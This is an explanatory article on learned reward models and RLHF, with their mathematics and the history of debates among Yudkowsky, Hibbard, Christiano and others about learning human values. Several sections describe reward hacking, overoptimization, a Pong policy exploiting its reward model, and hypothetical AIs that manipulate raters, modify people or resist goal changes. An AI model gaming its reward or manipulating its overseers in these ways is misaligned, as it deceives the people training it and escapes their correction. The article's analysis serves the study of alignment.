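# Learned reward models as successors to hand-written utility functions

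## Utility functions, reward models and trained policies

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output. Its developers fit the network to judgements, from people or other AI systems, about which of two outputs is better, rather than writing the scoring rule themselves. Companies use the scores to train the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

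Much of the theory of AI risk predates the use of learned reward models and describes a different design, in which a program contains a utility function written by its designers and picks the action it predicts will lead to the highest-ranked outcome. Writers in that tradition worried that the function would omit things people care about, that the program would satisfy it in some extreme way, or that the program would interfere with whatever measured its success. How far those worries apply to systems trained on learned scores is still debated, and the people debating it often have different parts of the two designs in mind.

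### The classical agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, laid out the older design in a 2016 talk. His example is a robot that has to fill a cauldron. A *utility function* U assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better, and for this task, in the transcript published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, U is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The input to U is the outcome itself, a state of the world or a whole history of it. Yudkowsky, in *AI Alignment*, gave the robot's decision rule on a slide:

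$$\text{output} \;=\; \arg\max_{a \in A}\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,]$$

The robot calculates the expected value of U for each available action *a* and outputs the action with the highest value. This requires a world model, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action. If the world model gives a 0.90 chance of a full cauldron after one trip to the well and 0.97 after two, those are also the expected utilities, because U is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore makes two trips. No other difference between the two plans affects the choice, because U depends only on whether the cauldron is full.

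No real program can check every possible action, so Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* describes the program as using "sorta-argmax". The program spends some effort looking through actions and outputs one that does well.

Yudkowsky's case for supposing that an advanced AI would have a utility function was that an agent without one makes wasteful choices. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides around the loop forever. Similarly, many people would take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but would also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is just the first one with a coin flip in front of it. Such a person will pay a penny before the flip to switch to the $5 million gamble, and if the coin comes up heads will pay another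 penny to switch back. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that avoids every such pattern behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and a utility function. The argument concerns the agent's choices and does not require a function stored anywhere in its code, although the cauldron robot does have one there.

The idea that rational agency amounts to maximizing expected utility comes from economics and decision theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists it among four theses of a "preferentist" approach and argues that work on alignment has to go beyond that approach.

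### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written utility function with a fitted score, and the search over actions with training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and then to answer questions by imitating example answers. Given a prompt *x*, the model samples an answer *y* one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it assigns some probability π(y | x) to every answer it could give. A function that maps a situation to probabilities over actions is called a *policy*. The language model is the policy throughout, and training changes its weights.

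To collect comparisons, developers have the model answer the same prompt more than once, and a person marks which answer is better. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

**Fitting the reward model.** The usual reward model is a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), at the end of the answer. To fit that number to comparisons, developers need a rule that turns scores into predictions about people's choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, provides one, and it depends only on the gap between two scores:

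$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. A gap of 4 predicts 98%. The *Bradley-Terry loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

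$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here y_c is the answer the person chose and y_r is the one they rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient on each score is about seven times as large. Fitting the model to all the comparisons moves the scores towards values that predict human choices well.

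Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 5 has meaning only relative to other answers' scores. The formula also assumes that one number per answer can account for everybody's choices, which is not always possible. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores will reproduce the pattern. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers people were asked to compare.

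**Training the policy.** With the reward model fixed, the developers adjust the policy so that its answers score well without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from a training set 𝒟. The second is a penalty. It uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

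$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5 has a log-ratio of about 2.3. The constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small β lets it move further away to reach a higher score.

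This KL-penalized objective has an exact solution on paper, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in one line:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy is the old policy with every answer reweighted by its score. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2, the better-scoring one ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 55 times as likely when β = 0.5. The ideal policy is therefore a probability distribution over answers that concentrates on the top-scoring answer as β shrinks. Training only approximates this policy, because it is impossible in practice to add up the scores of every possible answer.

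### What the score does in training and at run time

The algorithms that do the approximating are mostly *policy-gradient* methods. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the update to the weights θ has this shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make the sampled answer *y* more probable. The advantage A is how much better that answer scored than some baseline. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

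Suppose the policy gives four answers to one prompt and they score 3, 1, 0 and 0. One common method calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of the other three. (This example leaves out the KL penalty, which many implementations subtract from the score first.) The top answer gets an advantage of 3 − 1/3, or about 2.7. The answer that scored 1 gets 0, because the other three also average 1. Each of the zeros gets about −1.3. The update therefore raises the probability of the top answer and lowers that of the two zeros. The answer that scored 1 contributes nothing to the update, though its probability may still change because all four answers depend on the same weights. Answers the policy did not sample contribute nothing either. Methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also limit how far one batch can move the policy.

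The reward model contributes a single number to this calculation. The update does not depend on how that number was produced, so a person or a test program could supply it instead.

*Best-of-n sampling* instead uses the same score to choose an answer. Given the same four answers, it returns the one that scored 3 and discards the rest. Lambert stresses that this does not change the underlying model, so the policy will draw from the same distribution the next time it gets the prompt. The score is the target of an explicit search at run time over candidates that the policy proposes, and the reward model has to be present for every query. Lambert links related techniques to the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer. A hybrid, rejection sampling, draws perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keeps the best by score and then fine-tunes the model to imitate them,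 which puts the result of the search into the weights.

### Score, training procedure, policy

In the cauldron robot, one running program contains both the part that ranks outcomes and the part that chooses actions. RLHF separates them, and a toy example from Lambert illustrates the separation. A thermostat learns by trial and error to keep a room at 70°F. Its reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. After many episodes, it might settle on a policy of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

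The thermostat's reward refers to a band from 68 to 72 degrees. Its policy contains only a threshold, not the band or the reward. A separate training procedure produced that threshold by trial and error. Once training ends, removing the reward doesn't change how the thermostat works.

The same holds for a language model after RLHF. The reward model and the policy are separate networks, and the company often serves users only the policy. A network with billions of weights is much harder to interpret than a thermostat's rule. It could in principle have learned to represent something like its own reward internally, and neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor the KL-penalized objective shows whether it has.

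The phrase "the policy maximizes reward" is ambiguous. It can mean that training adjusts the policy's weights in directions that raise the average score, which is at least roughly true by construction. It can also mean that the trained policy, while running, considers its options and picks the one it expects to score highest. This second claim is about how a particular network works and needs separate evidence.

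### Other sources of scores

By 2026, a reward model fitted to human comparisons is one of several kinds of *grader*, meaning anything that assigns the score. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program instead, an approach Lambert and others call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the policy is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a script extracts its final answer and awards 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else, regardless of its reasoning. For code, the script runs unit tests, which are small checks that the program returns the right output for known inputs. For formal proofs, a proof checker verifies each step. Developers of several reasoning models trained this way have dropped the KL penalty, letting the policy move further from its starting point. Developers also combine graders. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model,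 used both checkable problems and reward models of general preferences.

A script can't check the answers to most requests, so developers increasingly ask another language model to judge them. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model chooses which of two answers better fits a written principle, and these choices are used to train a reward model. Rubrics are more specific. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts, and a model grades the answer against a ten-item rubric, which ranges from a hard rule that there be exactly five artifacts to a softer principle about engaging language.

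Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Its inventors turned the exact solution above around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) \;=\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels the extra term, so this expression can be used in the Bradley-Terry loss. Training then adjusts the policy directly on the human comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Each answer still has a score, but only as a ratio between the policy's probability for it and the reference model's.

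### Proxy reward and gold reward

The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimizes, whatever the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a true objective r*(x, y), which captures what the developers want but which nobody can observe. Experimenters instead use a *gold reward*, a measurable standard that is better than the proxy, such as fresh human judgements or a larger reward model that the policy never trains on. The gold reward is also a stand-in for what people want, so a policy could score well on it and still disappoint its users. By comparing the proxy and gold rewards, experimenters can detect *overoptimization*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

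Some tasks have their own reward, which can serve as a gold standard for judging a policy trained on a learned reward model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies this way for video games and simulated robots. They withheld each task's own reward from training, so they could use it to plot the policy's progress.

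## How researchers came to expect learned objectives

The cauldron robot's utility function fits on one line because a full cauldron is easy to define. Human values are much harder to define, and the people who discussed such robots mostly did not expect anyone to write those values down. As early as 2001, Yudkowsky described AI systems that would learn their goals from people.

### The complexity of value

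Short lists of moral rules were a popular proposal all the same. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that any such list would leave out most of what people care about. Suppose that human values are a sum, with one term for each drive in human psychology:

$$U(x) \;=\; U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

Yudkowsky thought there were hundreds of these drives, and 245 is only illustrative. Programmers who give an AI ten commandments can hope at best for rough copies of the first ten drives. The AI will go wrong wherever a copy differs from the original, and it will give no weight to the other 235. It might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty, because liberty wasn't on the list. Yudkowsky argued that even rough copies were too much to hope for, because people usually proposed moral statements instead, and these only make sense to a listener who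 already has a human psychology.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* presents the thesis that nobody could encode the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves in a page of Python code. The support for this thesis is mostly intuitive: the list has more than one item, and many of the items seem to lack short definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord thought people were too confident about it. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports his objection that the thesis is closely related to moral anti-realism, a relatively unpopular view among academic philosophers. Even if Ord is right, the practical argument survives, because a programmer can't use a simple moral truth that nobody has found.

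### Early proposals for learned goals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) separated three tasks: getting an AI to make particular decisions correctly, building one that can learn what "friendly" behaviour is, and building one that wants to learn it. He thought the last was the problem unique to the field. With a good enough design, programmers might in theory need no formal account of friendliness, because they could answer the AI's questions about hypothetical scenarios and real decisions, and the AI would generalize from the answers. He doubted this would happen in practice, since anyone able to build such a design would already have strong ideas about friendliness.

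In this design the AI's goals are hypotheses about something the programmers know better than it does, and what they type is evidence for or against those hypotheses. Yudkowsky gave an example in which the AI considers 100,000 possible worlds, and an action X is friendly in 90,000 of them. Of those 90,000 worlds, the programmer says X is friendly in 72,000, mistakenly says it is unfriendly in 9, and says nothing in the other 17,991. Because programmers almost never call X unfriendly when it is friendly, an answer of "unfriendly" would be very strong evidence against X.

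By 2004 Yudkowsky wanted AI to look past people's stated requests. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so an AI that hands over box A does what Fred said without helping him. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and should act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky expected to teach this to a generally intelligent AI, and said that writing it as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". His 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, again recommended detailed learning from human values.

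"Hand-written" describes the thought experiments in this literature better than its plans. A one-line utility function is useful in a thought experiment because it makes the effects of maximization easy to see. In Yudkowsky's designs, programmers would still have had to specify the process that turns information about people into goals, and he wanted them to understand that process before they ran it.

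Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, called the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend the *value-loading problem*. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to define happiness in terms that a programming language contains, and ultimately in terms of operations on memory. Bostrom considered this close to hopeless for any rich human value. *Superintelligence 20* summarizes the alternatives to hand-coding that he considered, including artificial evolution, reinforcement learning, and giving an AI temporary goals that its makers replace once it has the concepts to understand better ones. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), Bostrom named coherent extrapolated volition as a candidate for the best solution, but he thought it might be very difficult to implement and looked for easier fallbacks.

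Bostrom saw a timing problem in having an AI learn human values. An unintelligent AI may be unable to represent any human value, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its goals. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, replied that Bostrom had made ethics look artificially hard. Bostrom assumed that AI would master vision and social manipulation, but Davis thought an AI couldn't manipulate people well without understanding what they consider moral. Once an AI understood that, Davis saw no technical obstacle to making it comply. He suggested naming some admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

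Language models have since eased the timing problem. The networks behind reward models learn from a great deal of text about happiness and morality while they are still far from superintelligent, so developers can refer to those concepts without defining them. Bostrom's reply still applies to Davis's last step. An AI with the goal of making people happy might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres even if it understood that its programmers didn't mean that.

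### Learning from behaviour and from approval

Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile been working on a narrower version of the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If π_E is the expert's policy, the reward r has to make that policy at least as good as any alternative π:

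$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

Here s_t is the state at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero. The expert's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the reward by itself, and the method needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. It also needs an expert, and Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a non-human body.

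In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares, at MIRI, argued for learned objectives on safety grounds, because a superintelligent machine will act as programmed and its makers' formal specification could match their intentions poorly. He discussed systems that learn what to value from labelled training data, which is close to what a reward model does, and systems that model their operators' preferences and act on them.

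Paul Christiano, who went on to lead the 2017 experiments, wanted to avoid giving an AI long-range goals. In a post on Arbital, a website where alignment researchers published and debated explanations, he described *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their user would most approve of. He thought such agents would tolerate errors well, because a system needs only a very vague understanding of people to predict that they don't approve of being killed. If its model of the user is roughly right, it will ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, and the user can correct its remaining mistakes. The drawback is that the system has only as much foresight as the user.

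Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky that a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes some utility function, get that function slightly wrong, and kill its users as a result. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, so the question was how hard it would be for a learning system to detect the error. Ryan Carey commented that the answer depended on how the system chose its actions. Actions drawn from something like the human range might well be safe, but a search for the single most approved action could still turn up something extreme. The KL penalty in RLHF is a partial safeguard of the kind Carey's comment suggests, since it keeps the policy close to a model that learned from human examples.

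### The Arbital exchange

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (March 2016), Yudkowsky imagined asking an advanced AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. The AI shouldn't paint everything pink to make sure it gets every car, or release self-replicating machines that keep going after the last car is painted. Yudkowsky broke this problem into subproblems that researchers could work on separately, such as how to measure an action's impact and how to get an AI to stop optimizing once the job is done well enough.

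Christiano replied in the comments that almost all of these should become parts of one learning problem. The AI would treat "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. A user would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI could learn to avoid such plans without anyone having defined a side effect. His full comment on Arbital gave four reasons:

- Which of the problems are hard becomes an empirical question.
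- Vague philosophical issues become precise technical ones, such as how to get a higher reward in a particular environment.
- Researchers in the future will have better learning systems, so those working now should concentrate on whatever learning can't solve.
- Hand-coding has a poor record against learning. Christiano expected AI systems to learn even probabilistic reasoning for themselves.

Christiano did not think all learning was equally safe. Yudkowsky had asked how an AI that has seen a few burritos could make another one without poisoning anybody. Christiano distinguished between hoping that the AI extends the concept correctly to new cases, which he felt "hopeless" about, and having a process that can actually be run to check whether something is a burrito. With such a process, an AI that could recognize a definite burrito would earn its reward by making one, and would need no special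 training in caution.

In his answer of 16 March, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody could test the disagreement before it mattered. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure the world would last that long. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were too much like the training problems, while Christiano would take the result as a fair guide to superhuman systems. Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to rely on a system that its makers don't understand in the abstract. He didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel. An agenda by Jessica Taylor (2016) and others at MIRI presented several of his subproblems as research topics in machine learning.

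Learning is now the dominant engineering method. Its success only partly settles the argument, because Yudkowsky had already described the case in which learning works well on today's systems, and the two sides still disagree about what that success implies.

### Learning a backflip

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put a learned objective into a working system. They cited Bostrom among the people whose concerns they were addressing, and started from the familiar problem that it isn't clear how to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors.

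Their system ran three processes at once. In the first, a policy acted in a video game or a physics simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to earn more predicted reward. The second sent people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and asked which was better. The third fitted a reward model to the answers as they came in. The model predicted a reward for each step of a clip, and the sum of these rewards was the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

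The person judging might make a mistake, like the programmer in Yudkowsky's 2001 example, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

People had to judge less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share at around 0.1%. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match policies trained on the tasks' own rewards. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. On the driving game Enduro, the policy did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each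 result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks don't mean much.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, after 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and videos were their only evidence of success because there was no score to check against.

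When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which produced extremely long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg explained that a policy keeps finding new situations after the feedback stops, and the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations nobody has judged. Christiano had felt hopeless about a similar kind of generalization in 2016. Collecting new comparisons during training helped because a person could then judge the new situations.

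### Reward modelling as a research programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a general programme in which a reward model would learn what the user wants and reinforcement learning would work out how to achieve it. Separating the two lets developers switch to a stronger learning algorithm without collecting all their feedback again, and check separately whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. Users also don't have to know which of a system's many actions led to a good result, as they would if they had to demonstrate the task.

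Leike and colleagues' ambition was close to what Christiano had argued for on Arbital. They listed problems such as harmful side effects, resistance to being switched off, and cheating when no supervisor is present, and hoped that one well-trained reward model would deal with all of them, because people can recognize these behaviours without a formal definition. They assumed that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that judging results is often easier than producing them. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, they proposed using AI systems trained this way to help evaluate later systems.

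Leike and colleagues offered a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the AI behaves as it should. If H isn't empty, a function that gives reward every few steps only while the history so far belongs to H will make every optimal policy stay within it. The proof doesn't show that a network fitted to human judgements will come close to that function, or that training will produce an optimal policy. Leike and colleagues acknowledged the first gap by calling learning the right reward an assumption, and they warned readers not to treat the programme as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They also left aside whose preferences an AI should learn and how to combine them when people disagree.

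## What early theorists of AI risk said about learning from human approval

Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, but this was already in dispute by 2002. That year Yudkowsky began arguing with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, about Hibbard's proposal to learn a measure of human happiness from examples and use it to reinforce a more powerful system. The proposal resembles RLHF in outline.

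### Hibbard's happiness recognizer

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that written rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law against robots injuring human beings, are ambiguous and take judgement to apply. He worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when people are unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so that they could judge a plan by its long-term results.

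Hibbard's recognizer plays the role of a reward model in RLHF, except that it scores people's state, while a reward model usually scores an answer. Hibbard warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number. A machine that maximized average happiness might raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people.

In May 2003 Hibbard drafted a regulation for learning machines. Any machine above a certain speed, which he guessed might be 10¹⁵ operations per second, would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the system that recognized happiness. Yudkowsky answered that a drug that causes euphoria would satisfy this measure, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He expected the AI to appear to work until it was able to replace people with the mannequins.

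Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was describing a crude stimulus-response loop. An intelligent system needs a model of the world to work out which actions have good long-term effects, and he thought such a model would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and richer values grow from there. Hibbard said that he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that his model of the world gave him no reason to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. His example helps his case if an AI develops goals from its reinforcement as a child does, but not if the AI's goal is to maximize the recognizer's output, which is how Yudkowsky read the proposal.

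### Telling things apart and classifying them

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), which used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If so, a superintelligence that got its reinforcement from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

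In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard had said in an email of 5 June that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognizer would be more accurate than people and "will certainly not be fooled".

Yudkowsky agreed in his email of 12 June that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. An ordinary program can do that by comparing pixels. But which image counts as a smile depends on what the person who labelled the training examples had in mind, and many different rules fit the same examples.

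Yudkowsky told a story, which he said might not be true, about a network that learned the wrong distinction from its training photos. Army researchers train the network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classifies 100 new photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photos.

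Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) adds a count of the possible rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, each of them on or off, and a rule can put each possible image either inside or outside the category:

$$\text{images} = 2^{65{,}536}, \qquad \text{rules} = 2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

The number of possible images alone has almost 20,000 digits. Each new labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules, so narrowing them to one would require a label for every possible image. With any realistic dataset, the learner's choice of rule depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some generalizations to others. Nothing in the data guarantees that this bias matches the user's intentions.

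Hibbard answered on 15 June that people need to agree about classifications to understand each other, and that an intelligent enough system would learn to agree with them too if agreement reinforced it. By then he had given up on a fixed recognizer. In a design he had published in 2004, one set of processes keeps learning to recognize human happiness, with people's agreement as its reinforcement, and another learns behaviour that makes people happy. *Magical Categories* argues that even if this worked, the AI would end up mass-producing things that resembled programmers saying yes.

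Yudkowsky also thought that correction would come too late. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they don't count. Once it can, the vast number of smiles it produces outweighs the programmers' frowns.

### What neural networks changed

Readers who returned to *Magical Categories* in the 2020s objected that neural networks had since learned such categories well. The essay mocks the idea of getting a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games, but networks trained on game records now play chess. One critic asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it gave the answer Hibbard would have wanted. The count of possible rules is correct, but it doesn't show which rule a network will learn, and networks often learn one close to what people meant. They have also trained on far more than a hundred photos. Text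 about hypothetical cases lets a system learn what people think of things nobody can yet build.

This objection weakens the premise that a learner will probably draw the boundary in the wrong place. Hibbard's expectation has held up better than Yudkowsky's for familiar categories, but new moral questions are harder. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose family fought over whether to withdraw life support. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't settle her case, because the people labelling them wouldn't have needed to think about the considerations it raises.

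A second argument in *Magical Categories* is that an AI could fail even if it had learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful, it can get more of them by wiring human faces into permanent smiles and copying the faces. This failure, a case of edge instantiation, requires an AI that searches for whatever maximizes the score.

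One defender of the essay replied that the language model's answer about smiley faces is what one would expect from a system aimed at high ratings from people. That is true, but a system without that aim could give the same answer, so the answer is poor evidence of the model's aim, though it is good evidence that the model has learned the category.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake. An AI that valued people's long-term life satisfaction would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but he considered it moot. His concession is close to the first half of Yudkowsky's 2003 reply, about a drug that causes euphoria. In both cases, the recognizer correctly identifies satisfied people, and the problem is how they became satisfied.

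### The reception of the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The result was mostly welcomed by readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk discuss their work. One reader, who had worked on the mathematics of decision theory, called it the most hopeful thing he had seen about AI progress in years. But he complained about the "neural network black magic", meaning the long list of learning rates and layer sizes, and wondered how much of it could be derived from first principles.

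Christiano answered that developers who want to make a working AI also do what people want can copy the black magic from the existing system. Dario Amodei, one of his co-authors, added that they had left most settings of a standard reinforcement learning system unchanged, but had to increase the incentive to explore because the system was learning its reward as it went along. Amodei agreed that simpler designs would be better for safety. The exchange was mainly about whether anyone could understand the learning system, a worry Yudkowsky had raised on Arbital the year before.

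### Imitating people and maximizing their approval

Yudkowsky's most detailed response to Christiano concerned a more ambitious plan: train a system to imitate a person, have many copies work together on harder problems, and then train a new system to imitate the whole group. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote that the interesting idea was to avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning through exact imitation. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person, but a system that maximizes an approval signal from the same person might not be.

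Yudkowsky gave the example of people with an IQ of 90 who each work for one day. If developers train something much smarter to make these people output large numbers signalling approval, he expected it to "hack" them, because people are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimization without knowing it. His plan would work only if the group could become more capable without such optimization, and he thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break intellectual work into small pieces.

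Christiano also rejected the assumption that a system would be far more intelligent than its supervisor. In the comments, he argued that developers will already have built a system nearly as intelligent as the new one, and that this earlier system could guide the new one's training. On this view, people with an IQ of 90 would not have to supervise a superintelligence.

Imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky pointed out that a Go program that could beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, would be easier to build than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. An imitation that is only good enough to fool people could still have harmful properties they can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He hoped to have an overseer smarter than each system examine its reasoning as well as its output, and to find the situations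 in which a system was most likely to fail. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

RLHF combines imitation with training on approval. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the protection that comes from imitation should weaken as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

### Raters' systematic errors

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect learner would learn the wrong thing from human feedback. People who rate an AI's outputs make predictable errors, and the best predictor of their ratings will reproduce those errors. A system that maximizes the predicted ratings will favour outputs that people overrate.

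The Bradley-Terry formula makes the difference between random and systematic errors easy to see. Suppose an answer's quality is q, and raters add a bias b for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \sigma\big((q_A + b_A) - (q_B + b_B)\big)$$

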